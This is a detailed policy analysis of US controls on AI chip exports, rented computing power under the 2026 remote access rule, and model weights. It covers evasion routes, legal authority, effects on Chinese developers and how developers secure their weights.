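| Audit of computing power supplied | Use: how much each cloud customer consumed | Medium | Splitting the work between providers |

The response-delay check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip responds with a cryptographic key that no other chip has. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A response from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow response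 is less informative, because the chip may be abroad or the network may be congested.

Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on one that will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is trivial for Nvidia. The method can't find a chip that is in a crate or disconnected from the network. Avellar and Grunewald rate it high even though they describe how an adversary could make a chip seem to be somewhere else by using fast private lines or taking over one of the servers. Their rating seems generous for a system that nobody has run at scale against a determined opponent.

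Random return requests need no new technology. BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner a day or two to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If a data centre has secretly sold a share *f* of its chips, the chance that *n* random requests will include at least one missing chip is roughly:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a site has sold a tenth of its chips, nine requests would give a 61 per cent chance of discovering the sale, and 30 would give a 96 per cent chance. Avellar and Grunewald say the burden would be small, because data centres already replace about nine chips in every 2,000 each year. But to reach 96 per cent, a site with 2,000 chips would have to give up 30, more than three times the number it normally replaces. At a site with 100,000 chips, 30 requests would be just as effective and the work would be negligible.

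For the user checks, an exporter would collect the names of the buyer's owners and directors before the sale, then use specialist software to search company records for links to restricted firms. The checks are only as reliable as those records, and they don't cover what happens after the sale.

To monitor how chips are used, an auditor could calculate how much computing power a cloud provider had supplied to each customer by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the seconds they were active and the share of peak speed they achieved. A very large total would suggest that the customer was training a big model, but wouldn't show what the model was for. Some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons design, may not need much computing power.

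### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026 Congress was close to making some of these checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking, or some other system for detecting diversion, for exported AI chips. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to put the Act into the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

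The version that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It leaves the choice of method open, and periodic inspections would be enough. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an operator who can predict an inspection can prepare for it. The Super Micro indictment supports her objection. The department could meet it without any change to the bill, by choosing random inspections or a method based on response delay. The requirement also seems to apply to chips at export or transfer, so it would do little about those already in place.

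An industry group that includes Nvidia had said that tracking was untested and perhaps not feasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run Nvidia software that can report where chips are (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). This goes some way towards what the Act would require, but the policy doesn't cover every kind of buyer and Nvidia can change it at any time.

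The same package contains two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would turn the administration's current policy into law. The Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and one of its sponsors has cited Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company. The administration had commented on the bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

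### Have the controls worked?

China makes far fewer AI chips than American companies can buy. The best recent figure for its output comes from a doubtful source, a leaked transcript of what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supposedly told investors in May 2026. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. According to Tom's Hardware, Liang put Huawei's capacity for the year at about 750,000 chips, to be shared among all of China's AI companies. If each chip ran models at 60 per cent of an H100's speed, which is Somala's figure for the Ascend 910C, together they would do the work of 450,000 H100s, less than the H200s in Hong Kong could do.

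*Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in one quarter. Even if each chip brought in $100,000, including the networking equipment sold with it, Nvidia shipped more than a million chips in those three months. Most would have been much more powerful than Huawei's chips.

The difference in quality matters most for training. DeepSeek tried repeatedly to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's, keeping the Huawei chips for running models.

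It is harder to say how much of this shortage the chip controls caused. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit Huawei's output, and Beijing is blocking imports of H200s that Washington would allow. The chip controls may even have helped Huawei by giving it customers who would have preferred Nvidia. A ban on chips without the restrictions on equipment would probably have left a smaller gap.

People who think the controls have failed usually point to DeepSeek. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones. It built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and said that V3's final training run used 2,048 H800s and cost less than $6 million. These critics argue that if a Chinese company could do so much with so little, the controls only made it more efficient.

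The usual reply is that DeepSeek's own leadership complains about chips. Liang said in a 2024 interview that the embargo, rather than money, was a problem for the company. In the leaked transcript, he said he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model, received 16,000, and expected the shortage to last about three years. A founder talking to investors has some reason to blame hardware, but Liang had said much the same before R1 made the company famous.

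The H800 also weakens the case against the controls. Nvidia could sell it to China legally until October 2023 because the first threshold did not cover chips that exchanged data more slowly. V3 is therefore good evidence that BIS set that threshold badly, but weaker evidence of what tighter controls would have done. American developers could also adopt DeepSeek's methods after publication, and had more chips to use them on.

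Chinese companies' purchases are more persuasive evidence than their executives' statements. The companies have ordered millions of workstation cards that Nvidia may not be able to make, and some buyers are paying three times last year's price for servers two generations old. They wouldn't do that if efficiency had made up for the missing chips. The controls have left China short of computing power, but its developers have still trained strong models.

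## Restricting rented computing power

In 2023 BIS stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad, and many of them began to rent the chips instead. They turned to foreign data centres, especially in Southeast Asia, according to the Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The H20 restriction of April 2025 sent more of them there. Later that year Alibaba and ByteDance were training new language models in the region under leases with non-Chinese operators, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, citing the Financial Times. DeepSeek could keep training in China because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips.

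The Wall Street Journal described one such job in June 2025. Four engineers from a Chinese company flew to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the network would have been slow. They trained models on about 300 rented servers and took the results home. If each server held eight chips, the company was using about 2,400 chips that it could not legally have bought.

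Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, provides Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products and had been part of a Chinese games company until 2023. US officials suspect that some of the chips went on to China, which would be illegal. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no sign of this. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the US government has wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign parties that suppliers may not serve without a licence.

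Renting and smuggling can look the same to outsiders, because both may begin with a large order from a little-known company in Southeast Asia, and the paperwork may not differ until someone moves the servers. But renting appeared to be legal until November 2026.

### Earlier attempts to regulate renting

In October 2023, BIS wrote that it was worried about China's use of "IaaS solutions" to undermine the chip controls and was still considering how to respond, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*. IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means renting out computing power.

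The Commerce Department first tried to address rented computing power in January 2024, when it proposed requiring American cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency powers against cyberattacks, which did not require an item to cross a border. It would not have banned ordinary rentals or covered an independent Malaysian operator, and the department never finalised it.

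The AI Diffusion Rule restricted rented computing power indirectly. It controlled exports of closed model weights, and BIS presumed that some cloud services for Chinese customers would end in an unlicensed export of such weights. This restriction lapsed in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

That same week BIS issued a narrower warning that a supplier might need a licence to send chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the chips would be used to train models for Chinese companies and that the models could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) adds that BIS threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had broken no rule. Commercial training went on much as before. As late as 31 May 2026, BIS told bona fide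 data centre operators in guidance that they did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice".

Congress has considered a more direct fix, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear power over foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through the cloud. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. BIS had lobbied for the bill, but it was still not law on 18 November, according to WilmerHale. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

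### How the remote access rule works

BIS released the remote access rule in mid-November 2026 without waiting for Congress. The rule took effect on November 19, although BIS is accepting comments until mid-January. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to act. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

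The rule regulates renting indirectly, by controlling where suppliers can send the hardware. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country in group D:5, which includes China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

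Operators also need permission if they begin selling that much computing power to a Chinese company after their chips arrive. If a data centre in Malaysia does so a year later, for example, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a supplier shipping without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in writing. The rules still apply when the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because the exemption that US rules often give foreign products with only a small share of American content is unavailable here.

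The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported, according to National Law Review. A Chinese company that may not rent a large cluster in Malaysia without a licence could still ask an American provider for a cluster in Oregon. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to cover that case, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology.

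### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP", which is the sum of the TPP scores of all the chips that the covered companies can use. National Law Review has worked out how much hardware that is:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
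| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is low by earlier standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and BIS guidance in May 2025 directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. At about 10 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, 758 H100s draw just under one megawatt before cooling.

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 per cent of peak speed is a reasonable assumption. At that efficiency, 758 H100s perform:

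758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

A training run of 10²⁵ operations would then take:

10²⁵ ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 386 days

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice as many operations to train GPT-4 in 2022. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. Newer chips would take about as long, since fewer of them fit under the threshold. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut the time by up to half, because the chips do twice as many operations at the same TPP.

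The threshold therefore rules out training a frontier model on unlicensed rented chips in one place, but it still allows useful work. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The same training run would take about five months on 758 chips. A company could also use those chips to improve a finished model or to test ideas for the next one.

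Those 758 chips would be more than enough to run a chatbot. At the illustrative rate used earlier, 1,000 tokens a second per chip for half the time, they would produce about 33 billion tokens a day. If the parcel company in Shenzhen answered a million questions a day at 1,000 tokens each, it would need about 23 chips.

BIS adds "linked" data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between sites. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition of linked sites as those connected so that they "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole".

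It is less clear whether BIS also combines the access of unrelated Chinese customers. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that covered companies receive, which suggests that two Chinese firms each renting 400 H100s from the same site would together exceed the threshold. Katten describes it as access by a single company and advises operators to keep a count for each corporate group. A cautious operator would track both the total for each corporate group and the combined total for all covered customers at a site.

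### Which customers count

As with chip sales, a subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Suppliers must also find out whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a data centre's customers. BIS added this requirement to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight reads the requirement as covering control as well as ownership, which would matter where a Chinese company holds a minority stake but chooses the directors.

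The rule also covers computing power supplied "for" a Chinese company through someone else. The preamble's example is a customer from outside the restricted countries that trains models for a Chinese company, helps train them, or provides models to it. Without this clause, a Chinese developer could hire a Singaporean contractor to rent the chips, do the training and hand over the weights.

BIS has added a second test by reinterpreting an older rule. Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that this rule always covered data centres where such a company is the only or main remote user, meaning it uses more than half the computing power. The test applies to data centres of any size.

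A data centre can fail one of the two tests and pass the other. If a Chinese company uses 60 of the 100 H100s at a small site, the site fails the 50 per cent test, but the company's chips are far below the threshold of 12 million TPP. At a site with 10,000 H100s, Chinese customers could use a fifth of the capacity and the site would pass the 50 per cent test, but their 2,000 chips would far exceed the threshold. Nvidia told data centre operators in early November that 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. A large operator could follow this instruction and still break the new rule.

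### What suppliers must know

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge, under the EAR, includes being aware that the restricted use is highly probable. So a server builder can't defend itself by showing that nobody told it outright who would use the machines.

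In practice the supplier must collect evidence that it lacked knowledge. BIS expects it to obtain details of how the data centre screens customers, and to be able to produce them later. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives operators a strong reason to cooperate, since one that keeps its customer list secret may be unable to buy chips.

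### Existing contracts and recommender systems

Operators already providing computing power above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence to continue. BIS guidance of 1 December sets the deadline at 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products in an online shop or chooses the next video in an app. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system must do nothing else. Software that generates text, images or code doesn't qualify. ByteDance could presumably use the exemption for its video recommendations if it kept those chips away from its chatbots. An inspector would struggle to verify this, because the same chips can do either job.

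The exemption's legal status is uncertain. Katten points out that the preamble appears to contradict it by giving operators that serve recommender systems 90 days before they too need a licence.

### Licences for five countries

Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the customer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries too high. It will review applications case by case, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Holland & Knight lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies.

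Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt from the five-country licence as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its Malaysian data centres, but it still needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese customers. Local competitors have to apply for every shipment, which gives American cloud companies an advantage in the region.

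Washington has also pressed foreign governments to act. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower export control status. In November Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysian officials can visit a data centre in Johor more easily than BIS can, so their help may be more useful than another licence condition.

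### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of items. The 2009 opinion put renting computing power outside the EAR because it is a service. WilmerHale infers from BIS's lobbying for the Remote Access Security Act that the bureau thought it needed a new law.

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", and it has a good case for new shipments. Export rules have long depended on what the recipient will do with an item, and limiting who may use a chip is similar to forbidding the use of a machine tool to make missile parts. The existing regulations also count a change in an item's end use within a country as a transfer, which supports requiring an operator to get permission if it takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips arrive.

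The licence requirement is harder to justify for existing contracts. An operator that lawfully bought chips in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese company ever since has not exported anything or changed the arrangement. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified which prohibition a licence would lift in such a case.

BIS's claim about the older rule is even weaker. If the words "for an entity" had covered remote users since October 2023, BIS would have had no reason to write that same month that it was still deciding how to regulate them. BIS still encourages companies that broke the rule under its current reading to report themselves, though Katten recommends that they talk to a lawyer first.

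The courts may not settle this soon. Congress exempted BIS's export control decisions from most of the ordinary judicial review of federal agencies, so a company might have to wait until BIS penalised it before testing the argument in court. Few operators would choose to do that, because an operator that needs Nvidia's next chips has more to lose from a dispute with BIS than from losing one customer.

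### Whether selling tokens counts

A Singaporean company might run an open-weight model on 5,000 H100s in Johor and sell tokens through an API to customers, some of them in Shenzhen. The customers in Shenzhen don't choose what program the chips run, so they aren't renting chips in the ordinary sense. But the preamble lists "providing SI models to a D:5 company" as a form of indirect access, and selling access to a model could count as providing one. Jones Day summarizes the rule as applying to computing power used to train or supply models for D:5 companies, which could also cover these token sales.

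The recommender exemption partly supports the broader reading. A deployed recommender is mostly running rather than training, so BIS would not have needed to exempt it if the rule applied only to training. BIS also excluded systems that generate text from the exemption. This shows that the rule covers a Chinese company running its own chatbot on rented chips, but it doesn't prove that the rule covers the buyer of a chatbot's answers.

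If tokens do count, BIS must also decide how to measure them. If it counts the whole cluster as soon as one Chinese customer has an account, the Singaporean company would exceed the threshold even though the parcel company's questions use only 23 chips' worth of computing power. If it counts only the share of capacity that Chinese customers use, the Singaporean company could sell them about 33 billion tokens a day. The second method makes more sense because the threshold is meant to measure how much computing power reaches Chinese companies. That method would make the rule a loose cap on token sales from foreign data centres, with no equivalent for models hosted in the United States.

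Under a narrower reading, providing a model means handing over its weights, so the rule would not cover token sales. BIS could settle the question with a paragraph of guidance. Until it does, a host with many Chinese customers has a reason to move their traffic to American data centres, where the rule doesn't apply.

### Ownership checks and split contracts

The Chinese company in the Wall Street Journal's account first rented its Malaysian servers through a subsidiary in Singapore. When checks on Singaporean customers became stricter, it set up a Malaysian company with three local directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. On paper, the new company had no connection with China. Under the remote access rule, it would still count as Chinese, but only if someone discovered who was behind it.

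The supplier is badly placed to do so. Nvidia may sell to a server builder, which sells to a data centre, which leases capacity to a cloud reseller, which contracts with the Malaysian company. The presumption of knowledge penalises a data centre that gives no answer. It is less effective against a false answer backed by documents that look in order, which the supplier may have no reason to doubt.

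Splitting contracts is even easier. A developer that wants 1,500 H100s could rent 750 from an operator in Thailand and 750 from an unconnected operator in Brazil. Each contract comes to about 11.9 million TPP, just under the threshold, and neither operator needs to know about the other. Training one large model across both sites would be slower, because the chips must exchange data constantly and connections between continents are slow. BIS might also treat the sites as linked if the developer connected them. But the developer could train a smaller model at one site and run experiments at the other without connecting them.

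Katten advises operators to write audit and termination rights into their contracts, ask customers what they will train, and add up the computing power each corporate group uses across linked sites. These precautions are sensible, but they don't show an operator what its customers rent from other operators. BIS could find out by making large operators report their biggest customers and comparing the lists. The monthly reports it now requires cover chip shipments to American-owned recipients in the five countries, so they won't show what a customer rents from different operators.

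Late discovery does less harm with rented computing power than with smuggled chips. If investigators trace a rented cluster to a Chinese parent company halfway through a training run, the operator can close the account, and the customer loses any unfinished work.

### Early effects on Chinese developers

By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, and operators with existing Chinese customers had until February to get licences. Most claims about its effects are therefore forecasts. The fullest account is The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report that relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies.

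| Developer | Reported so far | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | Had not released its flagship GLM-5.5 in November as planned; released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model | GLM-5.5 in the first quarter of 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | Dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre; looking for capacity in Europe | Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027 |
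| DeepSeek | Training its next flagship models on Huawei chips | No date given |
| Alibaba | Training the next generation of its Qwen models on its own chips, according to its chief executive | No date given |

Z.ai's missed date is poor evidence that the rule works, because one of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to American developers' defences against distillation, which predate the rule. The rule may add to the delay, since the same source expected it to push back a model that Z.ai had still hoped to finish by the end of the year.

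Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so a release in mid-2027 would be about six months late. Internally, the company expects gaps of a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. That is a worst case, because BIS could license some contracts and Moonshot could rent below the threshold. Chips would be easier to find in Europe, where operators don't need the five-country licence, but a contract above 12 million TPP would still need a licence.

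Suppliers have reacted faster than the law required. According to The Business Times, the Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS had asked for licence applications in those countries but had not banned sales. If Nvidia continues, non-Chinese customers will also go short of servers, and part of the rule's effect will come from Nvidia's caution.

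The effects will probably differ between developers. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than their rivals do. That is hard to reconcile with Alibaba's statement about its own chips, unless the company uses both those chips and foreign data centres. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the change could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Triolo considers 2027 critical because it should become clear that year whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

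Companies that build products on existing models have hardly noticed the restrictions. Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, told AFP that very few of them train their own models, and that those that do don't need very high-end computing power.

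## Restricting model weights

A company that obtains a finished model's weights can skip the long training runs that the remote access rule is meant to prevent. It still needs chips to run the model, but running a chatbot takes far fewer than training one. US officials have tried once to control weights directly, through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, calls the rule the first export control on model weights. BIS never enforced it, but anyone drafting another rule on weights would face the same choices.

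### Classification 4E091

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if the model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. It put such models in class 4E091. BIS would presume approval for 18 allies and partners, including Japan and Germany, and presume denial for all other countries.

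Further training, such as fine-tuning for a particular job, counted towards the total, but collecting the data did not. If closed models had generated the data for more than a tenth of the training, the developer had to add the operations used to train the largest of those models. This made it harder to stay below the threshold by using little compute to train a model on a stronger model's output.

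BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because weights below that level were already on servers worldwide, and foreign developers had comparable models. Officials expected the next generation of models to make it much easier to threaten national security. They adopted a presumption of denial for export license applications because a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, and nobody could easily stop further copying.

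Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none above the threshold, and judged that for the time being their benefits to small companies and independent safety researchers outweighed the risks. A developer could also take an open model and add up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations of its own training, or more once the threshold had risen far enough, without bringing the result under the control. (The rule's preamble gives this figure as 2 × 10²⁵.)

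The threshold was meant to rise as open models improved:

threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and *N*

Here *N* is the number of operations a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open-weight model on a range of common benchmarks. Suppose someone published an open-weight model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer need a licence, but one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ still would. To give exporters some certainty, BIS added that *N* should not fall when training methods became more efficient.

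The reasoning was that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. The rule counted open models from any country, so a Chinese developer could have loosened the US control on American weights by publishing a better open model. Chinese developers have since published several strong ones.

### Weights trained or stored abroad

The rule also reached models that had never been in the United States. BIS treated chips under US export controls as part of the "plant" that produced the weights, much as it treats American machines in a foreign chip factory. A French company that trained a large closed model in Paris on Nvidia chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. Further training on chips outside US controls would not have removed that requirement. On paper, the rule also covered a Chinese developer using smuggled Blackwells,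 though it is hard to see how BIS could have enforced it there.

A licence exception let companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 partner countries store controlled weights at sufficiently secure sites almost anywhere outside China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. An American developer could therefore put its model in its own data centre in Malaysia to serve local customers with less delay, but the exception did not cover giving the weights to a Malaysian company. The rule also waived deemed-export licences for these companies' permanent employees, so a Chinese engineer at an American developer could work with the weights.

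The conditions for storing weights abroad appear in the regulatory text, which the policy archive AGORA has copied as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. Among other things, a site had to:

- meet the security standard for the US government's most sensitive unclassified cloud data, with an outside assessor confirming this every year;
- keep the weights on devices that held no other organisation's data;
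- limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights;
- vet everyone with unescorted access, and exclude people who had worked for the government or armed forces of China or another embargoed country;
- have no windows in the main server area.

A developer that kept every copy of its model weights in the United States needed no licence under 4E091, so these conditions didn't apply to it, even though those copies are at least as valuable to a thief as one in Malaysia.

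The text did not restrict API access and expressly exempted "intentional publication" of weights. A developer that could not get a licence to send its model to a bank in Brazil could legally have published the weights for anyone to download. Few closed developers would have done so, because it would have meant giving away their main product.

### Withdrawal and what authority remains

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025), the bureau complained of burdens on industry, harm to American innovation and friction with countries given "second-tier" status. None of these complaints was specifically about weights. The worldwide chip licences and national quotas had caused most of the controversy, and BIS dropped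 4E091, the control on weights, along with them.

The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, examined the announcement at Senator Warren's request. The office concluded that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn new regulations. The planned rescission wasn't yet open to review because the Commerce Department hadn't carried it out.

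BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, which could find no reason for the withdrawal. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted in its mid-year review that the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The remote access rule formally rescinded it in November and did not replace 4E091.

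BIS still has considerable power over closed weights. A developer needs a licence to send them to a company on the Entity List or to a Chinese military-intelligence agency, because those restrictions cover every item under the bureau's authority. BIS can also restrict a single developer by letter, as it did for hosted models with the June 2026 directive. It could quickly bring back a control like 4E091, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to seek public comment first. Such a control would have a firmer legal basis than one on rented computing power, because sending a file abroad is an export.

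### How quickly a model can leave

It is much harder to stop a file than a shipment of servers. Take a model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size that Woodward and Rogoyski give for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Developers often compress weights to 4 bits each, which makes the file:

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 bits = 11.2 × 10¹² bits, or 1.4 terabytes

A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary for a data centre, would take:

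11.2 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

Real transfers are somewhat slower, but even an hour-long transfer would hardly change the result. The file would also fit on a portable drive that costs a few hundred dollars. BIS takes weeks to review a licence application, and once someone has copied the file, no authority can recall it.

In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model. Within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum, and Meta's takedown requests could not remove every copy. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. Both leaks began with people outside the developer who had been given the file legitimately, and neither involved a determined foreign government. Developers take the same risk with every copy they place with a customer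 or in someone else's data centre.

The recipient still needs chips to run the model. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them could just hold the model's 1.4 terabytes of weights, and two ordinary eight-chip servers would have memory left over. Chip controls therefore can't prevent a Chinese laboratory or intelligence agency from using a stolen model, although they would limit how many people could use it.

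A licence requirement mostly affects companies that already have strong reasons not to give their weights to a Chinese competitor. It may stop a careless sale or an unwise partnership, but it doesn't stop theft. Keeping closed weights out of China therefore depends mostly on the developer's own security. The most useful part of the AI Diffusion Rule may have been its conditions on how weights were stored, which did more to prevent theft than the licence requirement.

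### How well developers protect their weights

The standard vocabulary for this comes from the think tank RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues catalogued 38 kinds of attack and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop:

| Level | Should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who take easy opportunities |
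| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, concluded that protecting weights from the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years. This is a problem for a policy aimed at China, because the attacker that matters most is a capable state, which could still steal weights from a developer that had reached the third of the report's five security levels.

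Leading developers reported progress on security in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. The controls were meant mainly to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups, and Anthropic did not claim they could stop the most capable governments. Google DeepMind tied the protections in its safety framework to RAND's security levels, with stricter protections for models that could greatly speed up AI research. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the number of staff with access to sensitive projects and begun blocking outgoing internet connections by default.

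Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. The AI Diffusion Rule contained a similar idea: if the weights could leave through a connection in six months or less, the connection had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For the 1.4-terabyte model, the limits work out as follows:

| Maximum outgoing speed | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 19 minutes |
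| 1 gigabit a second | 3 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 31 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 130 days |
| 0.7 megabits a second | 6 months |

At the slowest speed, security staff would have months to notice a theft. But 0.7 megabits a second is about 89,000 bytes a second, or some 20,000 tokens at four or five bytes each. A popular chatbot produces far more than that, so a provider can't slow every connection to this speed and has to make sure that any faster connection can carry only answers. The defence also weakens as developers find ways to compress models further.

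Governments have mostly asked, rather than required, developers to improve their security. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told federal agencies to help American developers protect their technology against hackers and insiders. In the same month, the European Union published a voluntary code of practice that asks developers of the most capable models to state which attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders and non-state groups.

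Attackers have improved since then. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March 2026 on tests against a simulated company network. Over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 an attempt. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

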